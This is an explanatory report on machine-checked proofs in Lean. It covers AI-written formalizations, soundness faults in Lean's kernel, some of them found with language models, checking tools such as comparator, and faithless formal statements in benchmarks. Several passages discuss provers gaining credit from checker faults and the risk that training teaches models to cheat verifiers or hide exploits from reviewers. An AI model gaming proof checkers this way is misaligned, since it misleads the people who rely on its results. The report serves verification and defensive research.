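A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip nearly all of the 13 million lines. They need to inspect only the final statement, the definitions it uses, the list of axioms and the results of the checkers. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparisons.

The definitions inside the proof are far more difficult, but a mistake in one of them could not weaken the conclusion. If the agents had defined modular forms wrongly, their theorems would be about some other object but would still have had to combine into a valid proof about whole numbers. Most research theorems don't have this advantage because their statements use advanced concepts, so a reader has to inspect the definitions of those concepts as well.

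Buzzard reviewed the files and said, in a comment published by Anthropic, that the work "proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". He also expects automatic formalization to find errors in the existing literature, reduce referees' work and make it possible to check mathematics written by language models, which currently takes a lot of human effort. He is well placed to judge because his own project had been working towards the same theorem.

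He added that such machine-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. Later parts of the Fermat proof did build on earlier ones through many layers, but an assessment by Claude that Anthropic published gives reasons for caution about others building on the proof. When the team moved the files to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

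According to the same assessment, the proof is not readable as mathematics. The team removed the agents' comments before publication, and many of the names are machine-generated. The versions of Mazur's, Wiles's and Ribet's theorems cover only the cases this proof needs, and the general form of Ribet's theorem is still not available in Lean. The project's documentation warns against citing these versions as the general theorems.

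So the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very strong evidence that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and it records exactly which results depend on which. It does little to explain why the theorem is true. This matters little here, because Wiles's argument and thirty years of commentary on it already exist, but it would matter much more for a new theorem whose only proof looked like this one. Anthropic does not think formal proofs should replace explanations for human readers, though it suggests they may be the only way to keep up with the amount of mathematics that AI now produces.

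### From olympiad problems to research

Neural networks were writing Lean proofs well before this, though for much easier problems. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a prover that solved problems from high-school competitions, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of that year's six olympiad problems in Lean, after people had translated them by hand. Newer systems have superseded both. The h1 agent, for example, has since proved nearly all of PutnamBench.

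*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* covers the systems that earned the two companies gold-medal scores. These systems wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean, and people graded them. This avoided the work of formalization and suited competition problems, which have known answers and experienced graders.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without experts. It at first considered one of its attempts likely to be correct, but revised that view after specialists criticized the attempt. When the challenge held a second round, Scientific American reported that language models were becoming useful for research but remained deeply flawed.

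Systems that work in Lean also moved on to research mathematics. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instead gives 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal, stated in Lean, for systems to prove formally. By 2 October 2026, the best system, Axiom Prover, had proved 40 of them. The next best had proved 34, and Axiom Prover's 40 included every theorem that any other system had proved.

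### Proofs in prose

A proof in prose leaves out steps that the author expects a reader to supply. Referees judge whether a reader could supply them, and they sometimes miss problems. Language models audited the files of the *Annals* dataset, and its team then reviewed the findings and found that 7 of the 50 published papers omitted an assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would probably have supplied them without noticing.

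Formalizing a proof exposes omissions in the written version. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) concerns a major result on quantum computation, and the project filed 25 notes on gaps found in the written proof. In one case, a constant in an error bound had to increase from 40 to 42 because the written proof had dropped a small term, but the theorem still held.

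Using a computer does not by itself make a proof reliable. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) examined a published proof that relied on calculations in MATLAB, a programming environment with no proof-checking kernel. Zheng found 11 defects that affected the proof and concludes that the published calculations do not prove the theorem, although the theorem may well be true.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 allow a more direct comparison, because only some of the results came with Lean proofs. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized every result in Lean.

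Later that month, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki reported an apparently reversed condition in one of these proofs, but withdrew the objection because the error was in their copy of the manuscript. The proof concerned playing many rounds of a game at once, and one step required the average chance of losing a further round to be above a certain level. The manuscript represented losing a round by a bar over the symbol for winning, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The Sienickis had therefore correctly refuted a formula about the chance of winning, which OpenAI had not written.

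Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. The reports vary in depth, and the Sienickis wrote some of them, so this is weaker evidence than 18 independent verifications. Later research also supports some of the results. For example, another researcher has announced a stronger theorem than the one on a lattice problem that matters in cryptography.

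The most serious remaining reservation is about the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer found parts of the written argument too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision. The result also has a Lean proof that contains no `sorry`. If the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, the theorem is true, and the reviewer's complaint is about how the manuscript explains it. Without the Lean proof, the compressed argument would leave the theorem itself in question.

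Lean can't check where a proof's ideas came from or whether they were properly credited. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A similar dispute followed in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalize and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

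On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and this time only some had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results had been formalized. If each group has one main result, that is roughly 156 of 372. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a company representative's estimate that about half the results were published without full verification. That is somewhat lower than the 58% implied by the repository's figure, but the two may count different things.

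A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or the company's own audit found the sign error. If Lean's kernel works correctly, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts can have had a complete Lean proof of the false claim.

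Few people had read more than a handful of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate. Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

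Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof of the right statement is correct, but they matter for the other results because screening has to be stricter when a generator is right less often. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how reliable its screening of the prose proofs was.

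Reading the manuscripts to find out is slow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other people's work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". That answer is no more conclusive than the manuscript, since both are prose written by a language model.

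The number of such papers is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. OpenAI has said it will keep adding Lean proofs to its repository, so some of the October results that now depend on human referees may later be formally checked as well.

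## Errors in the proof checker itself

A Lean proof establishes its theorem only if the kernel that accepted it is sound. In the summer of 2026, several people showed that Lean's kernel was unsound by finding faults that let it accept a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof.

One accepted proof of `False` is enough to prove everything else. Suppose the kernel has accepted a proof of some proposition p and also a proof that p is false. Then any other proposition q follows:

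1. Since p is true, "p or q" is true as well.
2. Since p is false, the true part of "p or q" must be q.

The argument uses nothing about q, so it works for any statement at all. Lean's version takes one line:

```lean
theorem anything (q : Prop) (h : False) : q := h.elim
```

This function turns a proof of `False` into a proof of q. A function has to produce a result for each value it might receive, and `False` has no values, so there are no cases to handle. Lean correctly accepts the theorem, which is harmless as long as nobody can supply `h`, the proof of `False`. If a fault in the kernel lets someone supply it, the same line proves that 2 = 3, or both a conjecture and its negation.

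A fault in a proof checker can be as serious in a feature that mathematicians hardly ever use as in how it handles addition. Existing proofs that don't exploit the fault are still valid, though, and anyone can confirm this by running them through the repaired kernel.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

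On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Lean's developers later described the case in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Kumar had found the fault himself. He is a co-author of Candle, a verified proof checker, and he used the "disproof" to draw attention to a company that builds on Candle. People who examined the proof could tell that it was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later and published a corrected version the same day.

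The fault concerned *nested inductive types*. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler internal version. In some unusual cases, this conversion dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, and a mistake in that part could lead to a proof of `False`.

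Lean's elaborator does check that part, so ordinary source code could not trigger the fault. But a Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which build definitions and proofs and can send a definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but its older version had an unrelated fault that made it miss a different kind of mistake. Kumar's proof put a mistake of that kind in the part that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and its developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

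Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both faults came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. According to the postmortem, checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two separate faults, but users must keep both kernels up to date. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 give the same advice to anyone who checks proofs from people or models they don't trust.

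### More kernel faults that summer

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired another soundness fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, such a program could already get a bad proof accepted by cruder means.

The developers then examined the kernel more closely. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness faults, including the two from July, and one possible fault. Only two of the five, including the Collatz fault, could let a false proof past comparator, one of the tools that rechecked the Fermat proof.

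Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more faults, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe the repairs. The first fault could make the kernel's result for whether two expressions were equal depend on which other expressions it had compared before. The second made the kernel's check for whether an expression was a proposition give wrong results for certain expressions. The third was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while Lean runs, and could corrupt the kernel's data.

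The table also includes a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that did not involve the kernel.

| Fixed in a release in 2026 | Location of the fault | Who found it | Another check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel (nested types) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Nanoda, if up to date |
| 21 August | Kernel (comparing expressions) | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda |
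| 21 August | Kernel (recognising propositions) | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Compiled code | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

The fault in recognising propositions is in one way more troubling than the Collatz case, because the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof, apparently through a single shared mistake. The first checks of the real Fermat formalization, in the days after 17 August, presumably ran on kernels that still had the fault. Old checks are therefore worth repeating on new versions, though this doesn't suggest that the Fermat proof exploits the fault.

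Proof assistants other than Lean have also had such faults. Rocq, an older one formerly called Coq, has had a series of them, and people have found seven in its kernel with a language model's help. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic commentary on the Collatz case, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs.

Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel partly to avoid Rocq's problems. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 then added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, including arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in *projections*, which take one component out of a pair or a larger record. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. The faults of 2026 also involved these features. The Collatz fault involved nested types,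 and the fault that nanoda shared let a proof misuse a projection.

Lean's kernel uses an outside library called GMP for large-number arithmetic, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version. The trusted base of the official kernel therefore includes GMP, as well as the few thousand lines of checking code, the runtime, the compiler that built them and the hardware.

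According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's faults require deliberately constructed input, so they are a concern for proofs from an untrusted source but not for someone compiling their own code. An honest mathematician would have been very unlikely to hit one by accident. A language model trained on Lean's verdicts has to count as an untrusted source, because training can reward any trick that gets a proof accepted.

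In all six cases in the table, a language model helped people who were looking for faults or reviewing code. None shows a model exploiting the kernel unprompted during a proof task. But a model that can find a fault when asked could presumably also find one while searching for a proof.

### Faults around the kernel

Sometimes a false proof gets through because the kernel never checked it. This happened in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 with the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. When `apply?` failed to finish a proof, it could leave a hidden placeholder. In some cases, another error then prevented the usual warning about `sorry`, and Lean reported success although the kernel had not accepted the theorem.

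*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found this in one miniF2F proof and two PutnamBench proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The kernel never received a complete proof, so the mistake was not in the kernel. The evaluation had treated the absence of an error message as success. These three are still the clearest examples here of a model gaining credit from a fault in Lean without being asked to look for one, although Lean's developers have long since fixed the bug and newer models outperform that prover.

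Some proofs need the result of a long calculation, such as whether a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation by applying definitions step by step, but this may take far too long. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but the trusted base then includes the compiler, the runtime and any hand-optimized code that Lean uses in place of a definition.

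When a proof relies on running compiled code, the compiled version of a function must agree on every input with the logical definition that the kernel reasons about. If the logical definition gives 0 for some input and the compiled version gives 1, someone can prove both results, and therefore that 0 = 1. Any other statement can then be proved from that contradiction.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. In one extreme case, a function for splitting text behaved differently when compiled. The company used this difference to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean marked the theorem as checked.

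The developers proposed a fix for the underlying memory problem about 90 minutes after the report and adopted it about three hours after the report. The remaining difference between the two versions took five days to remove.

The kernel had checked the proof correctly, given the axiom that `native_decide` had added. The `#print axioms` command lists that axiom along with the three standard ones, so a reader who ran it would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code. The Collatz "disproof" relied on an error in the kernel itself, which `#print axioms` doesn't list, so even a tool that permits only the three standard axioms would have accepted it.

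### Comparator

Compiling a Lean file runs any metaprograms it contains, and these can do more than build proofs. They can change what `theorem` means in the rest of the file, alter what Lean displays, or write to disk. Someone who compiles a stranger's proof and reads the list of axioms on the screen is therefore relying on the stranger's code not to have interfered.

Comparator avoids this by separating the untrusted code from the check:

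1. The person who wants the proof checked writes the intended statement in a file of their own.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data that cannot run.
4. It confirms that the exported theorem has the same statement as the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms.
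5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel in a fresh process, and it can also run it through an independent kernel.

This removes the untrusted file's metaprograms, the tactics and any compiled evaluation from the trusted base, but adds the sandbox and comparator's own code. It stops the fault that Hulin found, but not the Collatz fault, because it still relies on the kernel.

### Independent kernels

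If a proof has to pass two kernels, an invalid proof gets through only if both wrongly accept it. This is very unlikely when faults are rare and errors accidental. Requiring two kernels gives less protection against a generator that searches for a proof that passes both, because the search needs to succeed only once. The Collatz "disproof" combined two faults in an attempt to pass both kernels.

The protection also depends on how different the kernels are. lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's. Lean's developers believe it did not have the fault that the official kernel shared with nanoda. All the kernels implement the same rules, so an inconsistency in those rules would affect all of them.

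A second check takes little computing time. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and compares checkers, measured the processor time each one needs to check Mathlib. In November 2026, the official kernel took about 34 minutes, nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest checker about one minute.

The arena runs each checker on proofs that it should accept and on proofs that it should reject, and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. These are some of the November results:

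| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 |
| Nanoda | 97 of 97 | 148 of 150 |
| Lean4lean | 97 of 97 | 143 of 150 |

Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, so it is less complete than the official kernel on these tests. Nanoda wrongly rejected none, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* records the other two tests as declined rather than rejected. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, though many of the entries are experiments, such as checkers written in COBOL and TeX.

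The arena provides evidence about the kernels and can reveal unnoticed differences between them, but it does not remove anything from the trusted base. In January, Breitner and Hanson (2026) discussed the one invalid test that nanoda accepted at the time, a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner called it borderline because it could not lead to a proof of `False`, but the official kernel and lean4lean both rejected it.

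A perfect score means only that a checker handles the mistakes somebody thought to include, and Carneiro notes that soundness bugs tend to occur in situations the developer never considered.

When a programmer defines a new type, the official kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. The kernel used to accept these rules without checking them, but since August it has checked that they fit together. The check doesn't affect well-formed definitions, but it could stop a false proof that relies on a mistake in how the kernel generates the rules.

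### Verifying the checker

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly because one can state and prove theorems about Lean programs in Lean itself. The first part of the work, a usable checker, was complete in 2024. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

The second part is to define Lean's rules formally and prove that the checker follows them. By 2024, Carneiro had proved some basic properties of the rules, but others remained conjectures. One of these conjectures is *unique typing*, which means that if an expression has two types, those types are equal under the rules. Carneiro had published a proof of this for an earlier version of Lean, but found an error in one of the proof's lemmas.

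The error did not affect his earlier argument that the rules are consistent, because that argument can avoid unique typing, but he needs some form of unique typing to prove the checker correct. The consistency argument does not apply directly to Lean 4, because the newer features change the rules. As of September 2026, nested inductive types were among the last unfinished parts of the formal definition, so the proof did not yet cover the feature behind the Collatz fault.

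With a finished proof, people would have to trust the formal definition of the rules instead of the checker's source code. The definition should be shorter and easier to inspect. They would still have to trust the compiler that turns lean4lean into a running program. They would also have to trust the kernel that checked the proof, but could reduce that risk by checking it with several kernels.

The proof also can't use Lean's rules alone to show that those rules are consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Carneiro's earlier argument for consistency instead assumes set theory with additional axioms about very large sets. Lean's developers described the Collatz fault as a mistake in the implementation, not the theory, and a proof that the code follows the rules is meant to exclude such mistakes.

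### A bet on whether experts would notice

People could see that the Collatz "disproof" was a cheat by examining it, without waiting for a new kernel. In September 2026, two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on whether this will remain possible. One is a researcher with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib.

The researcher wins if someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof within a year that meets these conditions:

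- It passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's forum.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

The researcher argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on tasks that a program can check, and that Lean is an attractive source of such tasks. Such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. As the models improve, their tricks should become harder for people to see, and experience in security suggests that determined attackers find weaknesses nobody had imagined. The researcher also wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the kernel faults by cheating during training. According to the September release notes, the faults were found through adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

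The Mathlib programmer expects more soundness faults and more cheating, but doubts that a false proof could survive close inspection. Once comparator has exported a proof, it is plain data that can't interfere with whoever examines it, and Lean's own tools make it easy to inspect in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail other checks. For instance, Lean's elaborator rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" when it is written as ordinary source code. Code that bypasses the usual checks also has to call functions from a fairly small set, which reviewers can search for.

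Both sides therefore accept that the kernel may fail again, but they disagree about how quickly people would find out. The Collatz case does not settle this. The bug report came three days after publication, but a claim to have refuted a famous conjecture was bound to attract reviewers, and they could recognize the trick when they looked. The same trick in a minor lemma might have gone unexamined for much longer.

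The length of a proof could do more to hide an exploit than the exploit's subtlety. The Mathlib programmer thinks reviewers would easily find an exploit in a short proof but worries about one buried in an enormous amount of generated code. In 48 hours, reviewers could not read a proof as long as the genuine Fermat one, so they would depend on automated searches and other kernels.

The bet also covers valid proofs whose formal statement is subtly wrong, so the researcher could win even if nobody finds another fault in Lean.

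## When the formal statement differs from the intended claim

A kernel that works perfectly can still accept a theorem that differs from the intended claim. *Formalization* is the translation of a claim, usually written in ordinary language, into a language such as Lean. The resulting formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the original claim. A mistake in translation creates a specification gap that no kernel can detect, because the kernel receives only the formal statement.

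### Subtraction and division in Lean

Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so subtraction on ℕ has to return something for 2 − 3. It returns 0. On the integers, ℤ, it returns −1, and Lean accepts both of these lines:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (2 : ℤ) - 3 = -1 := rfl
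```

The familiar rule a − b + b = a is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers. If a is 2 and b is 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean. The problem concerns two sets. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The claim is that N contains all of M and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b comes out as 0 whenever it should be negative:

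| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so the claim is true. In the Lean version, N lacks 2, so the claim is false, and M instead contains all of N and more.

In Lean, division by zero returns 0, as does the square root of a negative real number. This can turn a false claim into a true one. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a proof that x = 0 does. It can also turn a true claim into a false one, since x/x = 1 fails in Lean for x = 0 unless the statement excludes that case.

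These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent. They spare users from proving that b is not zero every time they write a/b, and the theorems about division include that condition where necessary. They cause trouble only when someone writes or reads a statement as if the symbols had their usual meaning.

### Weak, false and vacuous statements

Unfaithful statements do different kinds of damage. These examples from the same audit are all based on competition problems:

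| Fault | The original problem | The Lean version | What a prover can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Prove an inequality about triangles and determine when the two sides are equal | Only the inequality | Prove it with less work |
| False | Mark the midpoint of every pair among 997 points, and show that this marks at least 1,991 points | The same, but the 997 points may coincide | Find a counterexample, but no proof |
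| Vacuous | Prove a fact about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N | Assumes that no number below N is a period, including 0, although shifting any word by 0 places leaves it unchanged | Prove it at once |
| About something else | Find the value of f(4, 1981) | A formula that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y) | Prove it without finding the value |

A false statement is the least dangerous of these, because a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. Trying to prove it wastes effort, but the failure can lead someone to the mistake. *Aristotle* (2025) reports an example from Harmonic's theorem prover of the same name. The prover worked through a few chapters of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which is written in Lean, and found counterexamples to four exercises. It proved all the other exercises it received and identified an unnecessary hypothesis in each of two of them.

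The other faults can all lead to false acceptances. A proof of a weak statement leaves part of the claim unproved, and Lean's output does not show which part. A statement stronger than the claim is not strictly faithful, but it is safe to rely on because proving it also proves the claim.

A theorem is *vacuous* if its hypotheses can never all hold, which makes it true but uninformative. One missing word makes the Lean version of another FormalMath problem vacuous. The problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits "positive", so its hypothesis also covers n = 0. In Mathlib, 0 has an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, from which a prover can derive anything without using any number theory.

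The effect of an omission depends on where it occurs. If someone forgets to restrict a theorem's conclusion to positive numbers, the theorem is too strong and may be false. Here the restriction is missing from a hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis too strong, so the theorem may be vacuous.

### An audit of five benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* looked for such mistakes with programs that inspect Lean statements by fixed rules. One program, for example, tries to prove that the divisor in each division is not zero, and reports the statement if it can't. Others search for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. Across 13 released variants of five benchmarks, the programs produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, they also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement is unprovable or vacuous.

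More than half of the certified findings (208) come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where the programs also produced 199 findings about axioms. If a file includes the problem itself as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

Dividing the findings by the 10,318 statements the programs inspected would not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in a different arrangement. A single statement can also produce several findings. Most findings are only warnings, because a file may rule out division by zero in a way the program doesn't recognise. Language models that read the code around ProverBench's warnings dismissed enough of them to cut the findings by 35%, without dismissing any confirmed fault.

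The programs also miss many faults. They cannot detect when a Lean statement omits half of a problem, because they do not compare it with the original text. Language models can make that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real.

Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The auditors tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the auditors corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. These are small models from 2025, and a current system would probably solve more of the corrected problems.

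Weak formal statements raise scores because they are easier to prove than the problems they are meant to express. When the auditors corrected such statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the provers' pass rates fell. A benchmark can contain both these faults and ones that lower scores, and their effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

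### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger conjecture than the one on the site, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Kevin Buzzard responded on the Lean community's forum that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before anyone got excited.

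Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then did so. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), he agrees that the proof is correct and that it answers a question Erdős asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two problem collections from 1997. The Lean proof settles the easier version and apparently has no bearing on the harder one. Tao explained that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the easier version, which therefore follows from a known result.

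*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls this a misformalization, but that seems too harsh, because the Lean statement matched the question as it appears in the two 1997 collections. Any mistake is probably in that text. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but he also thinks Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked the easy solution. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't confirm either explanation.

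Weak statements may be more common when a prover has to write the statement as well as the proof. Igor Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, had Aristotle do both for 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Lean accepted a proof for 97.6% of the problems, but Rivin judged only 67.3% of the statements to be faithful. If both figures are right, Aristotle gave a valid proof of a wrong or incomplete theorem for at least 30% of the problems.

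One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that every whole number can be weighed but left out the claim that there is only one way to do it. In another case, Aristotle proved some supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem.

The 67.3% figure needs independent confirmation. Rivin published it in a short online note that promotes his own competing system, for which he reports 97.4%. He links to the data but does not explain in the note how he judged faithfulness. No paper appears to accompany the note, and Harmonic does not seem to have replied publicly. The individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentage, because anyone can compare each Lean statement with the original problem.

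### Ways to check a statement

*Back-translation* works for Lean statements much as it does for SQL queries. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, first remove all comments from the statement and its definitions, so that the translating model has to rely on the code. But the translation can hide a mistake. A natural English description of the faulty set N would be "numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5", which matches the original.

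*Numerical sampling* evaluates a statement at particular values. Mei and Douglas are formalizing a large reference work on mathematical functions, which contains many equations like this one:

Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

Their program converts the Lean version into ordinary numerical code, picks values of s and compares the two sides. A wrong sign shows up almost immediately. But the program may miss the few isolated values where an equation fails, and it can't detect that the Lean version covers fewer values than the original. It also relies on each Lean function being correctly matched to its counterpart in the numerical library. It can't check many statements, such as those about limits.

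This check tests whether a statement is true, so it can also expose an error in the source. One graduate-level problem claimed that for every function f of a certain kind there is a constant C such that the following holds for every m and every complex number z with |z| ≤ 1:

|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of the Taylor series of f at z, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

If f(z) is eᶻ and m is 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)|, or |z|. The claim then requires |z| ≤ C|z|², so C must be at least 1/|z|. No constant satisfies this for all nonzero z near 0. The Lean version translated the false claim faithfully, and every language-model judge in the experiment accepted it.

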